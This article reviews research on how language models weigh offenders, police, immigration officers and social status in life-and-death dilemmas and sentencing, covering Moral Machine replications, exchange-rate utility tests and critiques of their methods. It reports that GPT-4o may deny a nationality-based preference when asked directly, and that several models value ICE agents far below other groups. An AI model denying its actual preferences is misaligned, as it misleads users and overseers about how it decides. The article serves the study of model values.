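# How AI systems handle culpability, desert and social role when weighing harms

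## What does it mean to let role or conduct change how a person's welfare counts?

Doctors, dispatchers, military commanders and courts sometimes have to choose who gets help or who bears a harm. Often they know more about the people involved than how badly each is hurt. One may be a soldier or a police officer, another may have a criminal record, and another may have caused the danger. Moral philosophy, medical ethics and law sometimes give different answers about whether such facts should affect the choice. Researchers have begun to ask AI systems the same question, chiefly large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), because people ask these systems for advice on such choices and may eventually let them make some of them.

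Most of the important distinctions appear in one case. A drunk driver has hit a pedestrian and an off-duty police officer, and all three are badly hurt. The only ambulance at the scene can take one patient, and another won't arrive for twenty minutes.

The case is realistic. *Injured intoxicated drivers*, an article for emergency physicians, notes that they routinely see both the perpetrators and the victims of drunk-driving crashes. In *Should a Physician Ever Violate SWAT or TEMS Protocol*, Morshedi and Mehkri (2022) discuss a similar case, in which a lone physician attached to a police tactical team reaches a wounded officer, a wounded civilian and the wounded suspect. They conclude that the physician should treat the suspect first, because he can probably be saved and the other two probably cannot.

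### A weighted sum

The simplest way to write down such a choice is as a sum. For each option, take the gain or loss in welfare (how well a life goes) that it brings to each person, multiply it by a number attached to that person, and add up the results:

V = w₁Δu₁ + w₂Δu₂ + w₃Δu₃

Here Δu is a person's gain or loss, and w is their welfare weight, which multiplies Δu when someone compares it with another person's. The crew picks the option with the largest V. Classical utilitarianism sets every weight at 1.

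Suppose taking the first ambulance, rather than waiting for the second, raises the driver's chance of survival by 60 percentage points, the pedestrian's by 40 and the officer's by 35. Suppose also that survival is worth the same to each of them, so one percentage point can stand for one unit of welfare.

| Who goes first | Gain | Value with all weights at 1 | Value with the driver's weight at 0.5 |
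|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Pedestrian | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Officer | 35 | 35 | 35 |

With equal weights, the driver goes first because he stands to gain 60 units and the pedestrian 40. If the crew halves the driver's weight, the pedestrian goes first. The order switches when the driver's weight falls below two-thirds (40 divided by 60). Over a hundred crashes exactly like this one, a crew that halved the driver's weight would save about twenty fewer lives with the first ambulance. A discount does not always change the order. If the driver stood to gain 90 units, he would still go first at a weight of 0.5, with 45 units against the pedestrian's 40. A weight of 0.99 would do little except break ties.

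If each person would gain equally from being saved, giving drivers a weight of 0.5 relative to pedestrians makes saving two drivers exactly as good as saving one pedestrian. Researchers who study language models often report such a ratio as an exchange rate, which is the number of people in one group whose rescue is as good as rescuing one person in another, according to a fitted model of preferences.

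Economists use weights of the same form. *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (Saez and Stantcheva, 2013) gives each person a weight for the value society puts on an extra dollar of that person's consumption. The weight can depend on facts that don't affect the person's own welfare but do affect how deserving others think they are. The driver's drinking would be such a fact, since his life is presumably worth as much to him whether or not he drank. Only the ratios between weights matter, so halving the driver's weight has the same effect as doubling everyone else's, and a crew that gives the victims more weight gives him relatively less.

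Using negative weights is a further step. Saez and Stantcheva note that non-negative weights keep their method in line with the Pareto principle, on which a change that helps someone and hurts nobody is an improvement. A negative weight on the driver would make his death a good thing even if no one else gained by it. Their theory covers small changes in tax, though, and a death is not a small change, so its results don't carry over to the ambulance case, which shares only the theory's form.

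### Desert, culpability, liability, role and affiliation

The usual reason for setting the driver's weight below 1 is desert, which is what a person merits, good or bad, because of what they have done or what they are like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* breaks a typical desert claim into a deserver, a thing deserved and a basis for deserving it. "The driver deserves a heavy sentence for driving drunk" has all three parts. "The driver deserves to wait for an ambulance" has a different thing deserved, and many people who accept the first claim would reject the second. Theories of desert differ on whether a wrongdoer's welfare itself counts for less. Desert also differs from entitlement, which depends on an institution's rules. If the ambulance service's rule is to take patients by medical need, the driver is entitled to be treated that way whatever he deserves.

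Culpability is blameworthiness for an act, and it depends on what the person knew, intended and controlled, and on any excuse they have. A driver who drank all evening and then took the keys is highly culpable. If his friends had slipped vodka into his lemonade, he would have been just as dangerous on the road but much less to blame. An ambulance crew will rarely know which of these happened, and may be wrong that he was drunk at all. A clinician interviewed in Mayo Clinic's *The impaired trauma patient* warns that a head injury can mimic intoxication, and recalls patients with severe head injuries who seemed drunk.

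Liability to harm is narrower. A person is liable when their responsibility for a particular threat has lost them the right not to be harmed in a particular way. If a bystander could have saved the pedestrian only by forcing the car into a wall, the driver would have had no grounds for complaint. Theorists disagree over whether blame, responsibility or mere causation makes a person liable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains, but a drunk driver would be liable on any of those views. Liability need not rest on desert. *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War* (McMahan, 2011) argues against the view that an attacker's desert may bear on the justification for harming him in self-defence. After the crash, harming the driver can no longer prevent the collision, but the pedestrian needs the ambulance because of him, and someone could hold that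 if one of the two must go without, it should be the driver.

The police officer's case involves both social role and affiliation. Her role is her position, which carries duties, risks and a legal status, some of which may not apply when she is off duty. Her affiliation is her membership of the police force, as distinct from anything she has done. Someone might put her first because the town will need her on shift tomorrow, which is a reason based on her role. If they put her last because they dislike the police, they are reasoning from her affiliation, and would presumably do the same to a payroll clerk who works for the force.

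### Five ways in which role or conduct can enter

Suppose the crew takes the pedestrian and leaves the driver. We can't tell why from the choice alone. A person's conduct or role can change how much weight their welfare gets, make them liable to bear harm, affect how much saving them would help others, create a duty that goes with a job, or serve as evidence. Only giving their welfare less weight implies that they matter less.

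If a driver's welfare is given less weight because he ran people over, his survival counts for less against anyone's, both in this emergency and in later ones, even if he is then a passenger in someone else's crash. Liability, by contrast, is tied to the danger he created. It gives the people he ran over a claim against him, but it has no bearing on his treatment if he arrives at the hospital next year with a burst appendix.

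Giving a person's welfare less weight and treating that person as liable to harm can look alike in a calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-defence reports a proposal, from Seth Lazar among others, that harms to which a person is liable count for less than other harms when a defender compares ways of averting a threat. This discounts the liable person's interests, which makes the two ideas harder to separate. But the discount applies only to harm that the person is liable to bear, and only when averting that threat.

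Instrumental value is the good others can expect from a person if that person lives. Emanuel and Persad (2023), in *The shared ethical framework to allocate scarce medical resources*, review government and scholarly guidance on rationing during the COVID-19 pandemic. They insist that instrumental value is not an independent value. Health workers could get priority because protecting them protects patients. In the weighted sum, every weight stays at 1 and other people's gains are added to the total. If the officer were due to run the evacuation of a flooded district that night, and the crew could expect her survival to bring others 30 units, helping her first would be worth 35 + 30 = 65, more than the driver's 60. On an ordinary evening, a colleague would cover her shift, so the extra term would be close to zero. Emanuel and Persad distinguish instrumental value from reciprocity, which favours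 people for burdens they have already taken on and is therefore closer to desert.

A job can also carry duties that affect the order of priority. Some fall on the person deciding, such as a paramedic's duty to treat by need, and others fall on the person in danger. Morshedi and Mehkri describe safety priorities from the National Tactical Officers Association that place hostages first, then innocent civilians, then police, then suspects. They justify this order by saying that hostages can do little to get themselves out and that officers sometimes knowingly risk their own safety for others, not by valuing one life over another. This reasoning explains the officers' place better than the suspects', since a suspect who is bleeding on the floor cannot get himself out either. It also barely applies to an off-duty officer hit by a car, who was not taking a risk for anyone.

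Conduct may matter merely as evidence about what will happen. If alcohol made the driver's injuries harder to treat, his expected gain might drop from 60 to 35, and he would lose his place to the pedestrian with his weight still at 1. A crew might also fear that he will drive drunk again and kill someone, which adds an expected loss to other people. That is a forecast, and on a widely endorsed principle it is no ground of desert: nobody deserves something now on the basis of what they will do later. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desert records counterexamples to the principle, and disputes over them.)

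A test of whether a model gives an offender's welfare less weight must therefore rule out other reasons for choosing against the offender. The patients must have the same prospects, the offender must not have caused the emergency, and nobody's future usefulness or dangerousness can affect the choice. Many tests of language models require the model to pick one of the options given. If the question leaves these matters open, a choice against the offender could come from any of them.

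A single label can also cover different reasons for changing how a person's welfare counts. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduces 62 medical triage scenarios for testing and steering models. Its "moral desert" attribute covers favouring both patients who were hurt while helping others and patients who were not responsible for their own injuries. Its "fairness" attribute rules out valuing anyone more for group membership, identity or prior actions, and so covers both affiliation and conduct.

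### How a language model comes to have such tendencies

A large language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units, that developers train on text. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections. (Engineers also call these strengths weights, but they are unrelated to welfare weights.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main stages. In pre-training, the network processes a very large and varied body of data, much of it from the internet, and learns patterns. For text, it learns by predicting what comes next. In post-training, developers refine the model. They may give it example answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) or reward it for the kinds of answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

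The training text contains many opinions about drunk drivers, police and criminals, and the raters have their own, though no one has to decide during training what a drunk driver's life is worth.

Models seem to get much of the basis for these judgments from pre-training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models already separate several kinds of moral concern after learning to predict web text, and that post-training reorganizes these distinctions rather than introducing them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studied reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training. Those built on Llama models leaned towards words about agency, while those built on Gemma leaned towards words about communion, and the researchers traced the difference to the underlying pretrained models.

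Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran a controlled experiment on the later stage. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers, and trained three models on eleven mixtures of those answers, with one group's share ranging from none to all. On questions covered in training, the models leaned further towards the better-represented group than the data did. A company whose examples split 70 to 30 on a question could therefore unintentionally produce a model that sides with the larger group well over 70 per cent of the time. Further fine-tuning on balanced data removed the lean, while other training methods often left much of it in place.

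*Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning largely set a model's values and that later training on preferences changed them little. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' result, probably because *Value Drifts* used a general-purpose set of preferences, whereas theirs was filled with contested opinions. It is reasonable to infer that a model could learn to give drunk drivers' welfare less weight from data like theirs, but neither experiment concerned offenders or ambulances, and Liu and colleagues used models far smaller than the leading ones.

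Many current models also have a reasoning mode, which some companies call thinking, in which the model produces a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before its answer. Reasoning can substantially change a model's answers to moral questions, so a result found with it off may not hold with it on. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, reasoning brought the models' answers close to the proportions in the training data, though they still leaned towards the larger group. Researchers have therefore started to test the same model with reasoning on and off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) does so for five leading models, and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), on healthcare decisions, does so for seven of its twelve.

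A model may not always give a drunk driver's welfare the same weight. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the setting in which a company deploys a model shifts the model's preferences between countries. The user's apparent role can also affect a model's judgments. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026), two small models tended to rate breaking the law as more wrong when the conversation suggested that the user was a debt collector than when it suggested a community organiser. A test of how models treat the victim's role therefore has to exclude the effect of the user's role.

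A model could face choices like the crew's in several settings. A dispatch centre might use one to rank emergency calls, or a hospital might use one to summarise patients for triage. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) has already tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on realistic triage-style scenarios. Military analysis is another possible setting, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks models to choose between targets that differ only in the collateral damage an attack would do. A self-driving car's software may also have to divide risk among people on the road, although it could seldom tell that one of them is a police officer.

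AI systems probably face this question most often when giving ordinary moral advice, as when someone describes a crash and asks what the crew should have done. *MoReBench* (2025), a set of test cases for moral reasoning, separates cases in which the model advises a person from cases in which the model itself acts. An adviser can often set out the trade-offs between several defensible options and leave the choice to the person who asked, but a system that dispatches ambulances has to choose where to send them.

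## How do models choose between offenders and other people?

Much of the evidence on how language models treat offenders builds on *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), an online study about self-driving cars. Visitors to its website saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each group had one to five members, drawn from twenty characters that included children, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. People in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million of these decisions.

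The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six concerned the characters: species (human or pet), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the car had to swerve to spare them, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

For each factor the researchers report an average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the difference that the factor makes to a group's chance of survival, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. For age it was 0.49:

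AMCE = P(young group survives) − P(elderly group survives) = 0.49

One group always survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1. They differ by 0.49, so the young group's chance of surviving is (1 + 0.49) / 2, or 0.745. In a thousand dilemmas between a young group and an elderly one, visitors would spare the young about 745 times and the elderly about 255 times. An effect of 0 would mean that age made no difference, and an effect of 1 would mean that visitors always spared the young.

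An AMCE doesn't measure how much weight someone gives to each group's welfare. In the dilemmas about age or status, both groups had the same number of members, so a very slight preference could settle the choice. Someone who gave criminals a weight of 0.99 and everyone else a weight of 1 could choose against the criminals every time, producing an effect of 1. Someone who gave criminals a weight of 0.1 could produce the same effect. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to vary the group sizes and work out an exchange rate between criminals and other people.

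Awad and colleagues ranked individual characters separately, including the criminal. They used dilemmas with randomly drawn groups and compared each character who stood alone on one side with an adult man or woman who also stood alone. A girl's chance of survival was 15 percentage points higher than an adult's, and a cat's was 16 points lower. The criminal ranked second from the bottom, below the dog and above the cat. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, called putting dogs before criminals unethical.

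The ranking compares the dog and the criminal with an adult across many dilemmas, so it doesn't show whether people would save the dog or the criminal if they had to choose between the two. Visitors to the site also weren't told what the criminal had done. They had chosen to visit, and most were young, male and university-educated. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that people seem to favor treating others unequally because the dilemmas force them to choose.

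### Poverty, guilt and jaywalking

Guilt is not one of the nine factors. Criminals are included under social status, for which the site sorted characters into three tiers. The high tier contained executives, doctors and pregnant women, the middle tier contained ordinary men and women, and the low tier contained homeless people and criminals. A choice against the low tier could therefore reflect a view about crime or contempt for the poor.

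The published human figure for status avoids this problem. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that they excluded every dilemma containing a criminal, a doctor or a pregnant woman, leaving only homeless people and executives. They add that including those dilemmas gives an effect of similar size. The figure is therefore about wealth and standing, and has little to do with offenders.

When a study groups homeless people and criminals in one low-status tier, its average can hide opposite tendencies. Suppose a model saves the homeless person 80 per cent of the time and the criminal 20 per cent of the time. If the two appear equally often, the low tier is saved in half of all dilemmas, and the measured status effect is zero even though the model favours homeless people and disfavours criminals.

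The law factor comes closer to measuring responsibility for the danger. Awad and colleagues calculated it only from dilemmas with two groups of pedestrians, one crossing on a green signal and the other on a red one. The jaywalkers are in the car's path partly because they ignored the signal, although they didn't cause its brakes to fail. It would be hard to argue that anyone deserves to die for crossing on red, but if the car must hit someone, the people who took the risk arguably have a weaker complaint than those who waited for the light. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted a related rule, which forbids sacrificing uninvolved people for the sake of those who helped create the risk.

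Visitors from all three of the study's broad cultural groups moderately preferred the lawful pedestrians. This preference was weaker in poorer countries and in those with weaker institutions, presumably because people there see rules broken more often and punished less. The preference for high-status people was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. The two preferences seem to reflect different attitudes, which is another reason not to treat the status effect as a measure of how people see wrongdoing.

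### Language models in the same dilemmas

Kazuhiro Takemoto first put the Moral Machine dilemmas to language models in a 2024 study of four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the work to 52 models. Most answered either 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios, choosing "Case 1" or "Case 2" each time. These models are now old, but the study gives separate results for law and status.

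The table shows the law effects, with each one converted into a survival rate in the same way as the age effect above.

| Who chose | Law effect | Share of dilemmas in which lawful pedestrians survive |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3 to 0.4 | 65 to 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 0.7 | 85% |
| GPT-3.5, later versions | about 0 | about 50% |
| GPT-4 | 0.6 | 80% |
| Most GPT-4o models | 0.8 | 90% |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 85% |
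| Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters | 0.5 | 75% |
| Gemma models | about 0 | about 50% |

Several of the larger models disfavored jaywalkers more strongly than people did. Since both groups could be the same size, this may only mean that the models broke ties more consistently. An update to GPT-3.5 removed a strong preference within a few months, so a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

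Some models reversed the human preference on social status. Humans favoured the high-status group with an effect of about 0.3, while Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the low-status group by about the same amount. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that the models were protecting people who seemed vulnerable. That is plausible for the homeless people in the low-status group, but it doesn't obviously explain why models would favour the criminals in it.

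Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested 19 models in 107 languages. They wrote 460 scenarios in English, machine-translated them, and presented the two options in both orders, for a total of 98,440 questions. They dropped the law factor and kept criminals and homeless people together in the low-status tier. The models furthest from human preferences tended to be the most extreme, and often favoured high-status people more strongly than humans do. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found the opposite for some Claude models, but Jin and colleagues tested no Claude models and worded the question differently.

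The wording of the prompt may matter a good deal. Jin and colleagues ended theirs with an unfinished sentence about whom the car "should save". In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) posed 6,500 dilemmas in ten languages, telling the model that it was the car and asking it to choose between two scenarios. They found that Llama 3 departed sharply from human values and even preferred saving fewer people to saving more, but Jin and colleagues found two Llama 3 models among the three closest to human preferences. The difference may arise because some models took the choice of scenario to mean whom to save when it meant whom to run over. Their measured preferences would then all be reversed, including any about criminals.

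Refusals also affect which models a study can include. Vida and colleagues had to exclude all three of their Llama 2 models because the models wouldn't answer. In one refusal, the model listed criminals among the living beings it could not harm. That is a fairly clear statement of equal treatment, but a forced-choice study can't record it as a preference. Jin and colleagues found that newer models refused much more often than older ones, and that the newer models refused less often when the choice was about species or numbers than when it was about gender.

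The largest repetition so far is Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. It covers 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Standard models answered 10,000 scenarios, and models that reason before answering got 5,000. For each configuration, Takemoto calculated the nine effects and measured their overall distance from the nine human ones. The distance D shrank as the size S grew:

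D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model with ten times as many parameters is about 21 per cent closer to the human pattern, and one with a hundred times as many is about 37 per cent closer. Size explained about half of the variation between models. Reasoning also brought models closer, especially the small ones.

This trend is weak evidence about how models treat offenders. The distance combines all nine effects, so it can shrink because a model matches people better on age or species, even if its treatment of jaywalkers stays the same or moves further from theirs. Moving closer to people is also not always an improvement. A model that treated homeless people and executives alike would have to start favouring executives to match the human answers on status.

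### A test of the word "criminal"

Aggarwal, Gorti and colleagues (2026) considered criminals separately from the poor in *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They wrote 50 dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes will kill either a group of criminals or some other group, such as women. They gave these to six small models: two with 3 to 4 billion parameters, two ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion, and two "distilled" models of the same size as the second pair, trained to imitate the written reasoning of a much bigger model. The score is the average probability of choosing the criminals.

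| Kind of model | Model | Probability of choosing the criminals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5 4B | 100% |
| 3 to 4 billion parameters | Llama 3.2 3B | 87.3% |
| 7 to 8 billion, ordinary | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.4% |
| 7 to 8 billion, ordinary | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% |
| 7 to 8 billion, distilled | Distill-Qwen-7B | 95.7% |
| 7 to 8 billion, distilled | Distill-Llama-8B | 58.6% |

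Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the smallest models are biased against criminals, that larger ones lose the bias, and that distillation brings it back, but their sample prompt suggests the opposite. It states that the car "should save" one of two options, and lists the criminals as Choice 0. The score is the probability of the answer 0, so a high score means saving the criminals. The paper defines bias as consistently choosing the non-criminal group. By that definition, the two ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters would be biased, and the other four would not.

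Even the reversed reading is uncertain, because the criminals seem to have been Choice 0 every time. The scoring formula equates the criminals with 0, and the researchers mention varying only the other group. A model that always answered 0 would therefore score 100 per cent regardless of who was in each group. Qwen 2.5 4B answered 0 on all 50 prompts. Jin and colleagues had used a very similar prompt with the groups in both orders, which would have revealed such a habit.

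The scores aren't on the same scale either. For the distilled models, the figure is the share of 0 among answers of 0 or 1. For the others it is the probability of 0 among all the words and symbols the model could produce next. A score of 0.8 per cent thus doesn't mean that Llama 3.1 8B saved the other group 99.2 per cent of the time. If the probability of 1 had been 0.4 per cent, the model would have favoured the criminals two to one. (The researchers report that it did in fact favour the other group, but the score alone can't show by how much.)

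They also tried to trace the preference inside the networks, in five steps:

1. They converted each layer's internal state into the answer the model would give if processing stopped there, a technique known as the logit lens.
2. They looked for attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, that focused more on words about criminals than on words about the other group.
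3. They switched off the heads they had found, one at a time, and measured how far the probability of choosing the criminals moved.
4. They drew a line through the model's internal representations from positive words to negative ones, and located "Criminal" and other words along it.
5. They calculated which words a head makes more likely when it processes "Criminal".

The logit lens results and the results of switching off attention heads both depend on the disputed answers. In Qwen 2.5 4B, option 0 was already ahead at the first layer, before the network had done much processing of the scenario, which looks more like a default preference for that option than a response to the scenario. In the two ordinary 7 to 8 billion parameter models, option 0 overtook option 1 around layers 8 to 10 and then fell behind. Aggarwal and colleagues interpret this as later layers suppressing a bias, but in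 Llama 3.1 8B the probability of option 0 never rose above 4.3 per cent at any layer, so there was little to suppress. Switching off the most influential head changed the probability by less than two percentage points in every model. The change was also an increase, which is odd if those heads were driving the choice of option 0.

The other three steps are sounder because they examine how the networks process the word "criminal", not which option they chose. Every model had attention heads that focused more on words about criminals. "Criminal" was the most negative of the tested words in all six models. In the distilled Qwen model, neutral words such as "Scientist" and "Citizen" had also moved to the negative side, and the heads under study promoted words such as "dirty" and "worthless". So the word has negative associations in these networks. But the distilled Qwen model also chose option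 0, saving the criminals, 95.7 per cent of the time. Either the associations didn't decide the choice or the position of the option did. Repeating the 50 prompts with the options swapped, and again with "kill" in place of "save", would do much to settle this.

An earlier part of the same paper addresses culpability more directly. The researchers gave larger models dilemmas in seven tiers, one of which varied whether a person at risk had caused the situation, and labelled the responses as biased, unbiased or ambiguous. They labelled 25 per cent of Claude's responses "biased" in the responsibility tier, against 75 per cent when race or gender was involved. The label seems to mean that the model called the choice biased, so Claude may have found responsibility a more acceptable basis for choosing than race or gender. But the rate was similar, at 21.7 per cent, when the choice was purely numerical,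 so little of this result is specific to responsibility.

### When the model knows what the offender did

The label "criminal" is too vague to describe a person well. It covers both a shoplifter convicted ten years ago and a murderer on the run, and a model that rejects one might well help the other. A sentencing case supplies the missing facts. It also makes desert an explicit question, since a judge has to decide what punishment the offender should receive for the crime.

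Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, kept the crime fixed and changed only the offender's job. The defendant had embezzled money from patients, and was either a doctor or a receptionist. Liu put each version to five models, aiming for ten valid answers, and asked for a verdict and a sentence in years. Claude Sonnet 4 never gave a usable answer. The other four gave these average sentences:

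| Model | Receptionist | Doctor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 3.05 years | 3.21 years | about 2 months longer for the doctor |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 3.40 years | 3.35 years | less than 1 month shorter |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.08 years | 3.14 years | about 13 months longer |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.94 years | 3.67 years | about 3 months shorter |

In the human study that Liu uses for comparison, people gave the high-status defendant about eight months more. The models gave a little under three months more on average, but the difference is close to zero without DeepSeek V3.1. With ten answers per version, the small gaps could easily be chance.

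Liu classes a longer sentence for the doctor as a halo effect, the tendency for one impressive trait to colour other judgments. A halo would normally help a defendant, though. Patients have to trust their doctor, so a doctor who steals from them arguably betrays a greater trust than a receptionist who does the same, and is therefore more culpable. DeepSeek V3.1 may have given the doctor a longer sentence for that reason, but the study can't distinguish this from resentment of high earners. Testing a crime unrelated to the job, such as burgling a stranger's house, would better separate the two explanations.

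The same study described a student who lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. Liu asked the models to rate the student's trustworthiness and moral character on nine-point scales. All five models rated her higher when the classmate broke the iPad, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. People in an earlier experiment rated her 0.5 points higher. If a model let moral character affect how much a person's welfare counts, victims would have an advantage over bystanders as well as offenders, merely because of something that happened to them.

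In a second scenario, a woman is sexually assaulted. In one version, she had first consented to intimacy and then withdrawn her consent. People rated her character about 0.9 points lower in that version. The two ChatGPT models, the only models to rate both versions, gave her the maximum of 9 in each. Since neither model could rate her higher than 9, the identical ratings don't establish that they judged her the same in both versions.

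## Do models value police, immigration officers and soldiers less than others?

Some models seem to value US immigration officers less than other people, at least in one kind of test. There is much less evidence on police and almost none on soldiers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed the test in *Utility Engineering* while studying whether language models have consistent preferences. It produces an exchange rate between two groups, unlike the Moral Machine dilemmas about age and status.

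### From paired choices to an exchange rate

The researchers first make a model choose between two outcomes. For instance, in one option 10 people from Japan survive a terminal illness, and in the other 50 people from the United States do. They ask which state of the world the model would prefer and allow only the answers "A" and "B". They ask each question repeatedly, in both orders, and record how often the model picks each outcome. If the model always answers "A", the result counts as a tie.

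Next, they fit a utility to each outcome, which is a number that is higher for outcomes the model picks more often. They use a Thurstonian model, in which an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and it rises towards 100 per cent as x's average rises further above the other.

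For each group, the researchers then draw a curve through the utilities of saving different numbers of its members:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The constant b is the utility of saving one member, and the slope a measures how strongly the model responds to the number of people saved. Saving 100 people instead of 10 adds as much utility as saving 10 instead of 1. The exchange rate between two groups comes from the group sizes at which their curves give equal utility.

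Suppose a model prefers saving ten teachers to saving ten police officers in 84 per cent of its answers. If the two variances add up to 1, the gap in utility is 1, because 84 per cent of a standard bell curve lies below 1. Suppose also that the gap is the same at every group size, and that the fitted curves are:

Teachers: U(N) = 0.5 ln N + 1

Police officers: U(N) = 0.5 ln N

Saving one teacher has a utility of 1. Saving N police officers has the same utility when ln N is 2, which makes N about 7.4. The model's exchange rate is therefore about 7.4 officers to one teacher.

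That figure depends heavily on the slope, which measures how strongly the model responds to numbers. In the table, only the slope changes, and the preference between equal groups stays at 84 per cent.

| Slope a | Police officers equal to one teacher | How often the model saves 100 teachers rather than one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 99% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 87% |
| 0.113 | about 7,000 | 70% |

So a huge exchange rate can come from a strong preference between the groups or from choices that depend little on how many people are in them. In the last row, the model saves one teacher instead of a hundred about 30 per cent of the time. Its rate of 7,000 to 1 therefore suggests insensitivity to numbers at least as much as a low value placed on the police.

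If the two slopes differ, the rate also changes with the size of the groups. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get a single figure.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o values saving one person from Japan about as much as saving ten from the United States, though they add that it may deny this preference when asked directly. The largest models' answers were mostly consistent, with under 1 per cent of sampled triples forming a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. But a model can be consistent within one question format and still answer differently in another. The study also compared only nationalities, animal species and particular people, and included no occupations.

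### Immigration officers

Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous blogger, repeated the exchange-rate experiment on newer models and added categories. One set of categories, on immigration, included several descriptions of immigrants, native-born Americans, and agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country illegally.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 valued ICE agents least of the groups compared. The table gives the exchange rates, meaning the number of ICE agents each model valued the same as one person from each other group. Arctotherium published some of these rates, and the others follow from them by division.

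| Person saved | ICE agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 | ICE agents, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Undocumented immigrant | about 7,000 | about 33 |
| Legal immigrant | about 1,750 | 33 |
| Skilled immigrant | about 1,000 | about 33 |
| Native-born American | 100 to 175 | 11 to 17 |
| "Illegal alien" | 100 to 175 | 3 |

The ratio of 7,000 to 1 compares undocumented immigrants, at the top of Haiku's ranking, with ICE agents, at the bottom. Haiku also ranks undocumented immigrants above native-born Americans by more than 40 to 1, so much of the gap has nothing to do with ICE. Comparing ICE agents with native-born Americans is better, and gives a ratio of between 100 and 175 to 1, which is still very large if it means what it appears to mean.

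The table also gives a reason to doubt that the scores measure how much models value people's lives. "Undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" are two names for the same people, yet Haiku valued the first between 40 and 70 times as much as the second, and GPT-5 valued it about 11 times as much. A model that valued these people's lives regardless of what they were called would give both names the same score. On the method's logarithmic scale, the change of name moves the score a little under half of the way from undocumented immigrants to ICE agents for Haiku, and about two-thirds of the way for GPT-5.

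Models from several companies gave ICE agents low scores. Arctotherium also lists them among the most disfavored groups for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2. The exception was Grok 4 Fast, made by Elon Musk's xAI. Arctotherium called it the only truly egalitarian model and suspects that xAI made it so deliberately. That is at least feasible, since Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's utilities on purpose.

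### Police, soldiers, veterans and prisoners

The only evidence on police is a remark, made without figures, by the editors who republished Arctotherium's work. They wrote that most models valued ICE agents less "along with other law enforcers". There appear to be no published exchange rates for soldiers, veterans or prisoners. The tests with the word "criminal" don't measure how models value prisoners, because some prisoners are awaiting trial and many people with convictions have never been to prison.

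The closest work on veterans, *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026), tests models in Ukrainian and English for stereotypes about veterans and people displaced within their own country. It covers 120 stereotypes, 74 of them about veterans. Each set of test sentences has one that expresses a stereotype, one that counters it, and one about the same group but unrelated to the stereotype. In Ukrainian, four of the six models tested preferred the stereotypical sentences about at least one of the two groups, and the preference was stronger for displaced people than for veterans. In English, the models were mostly balanced.

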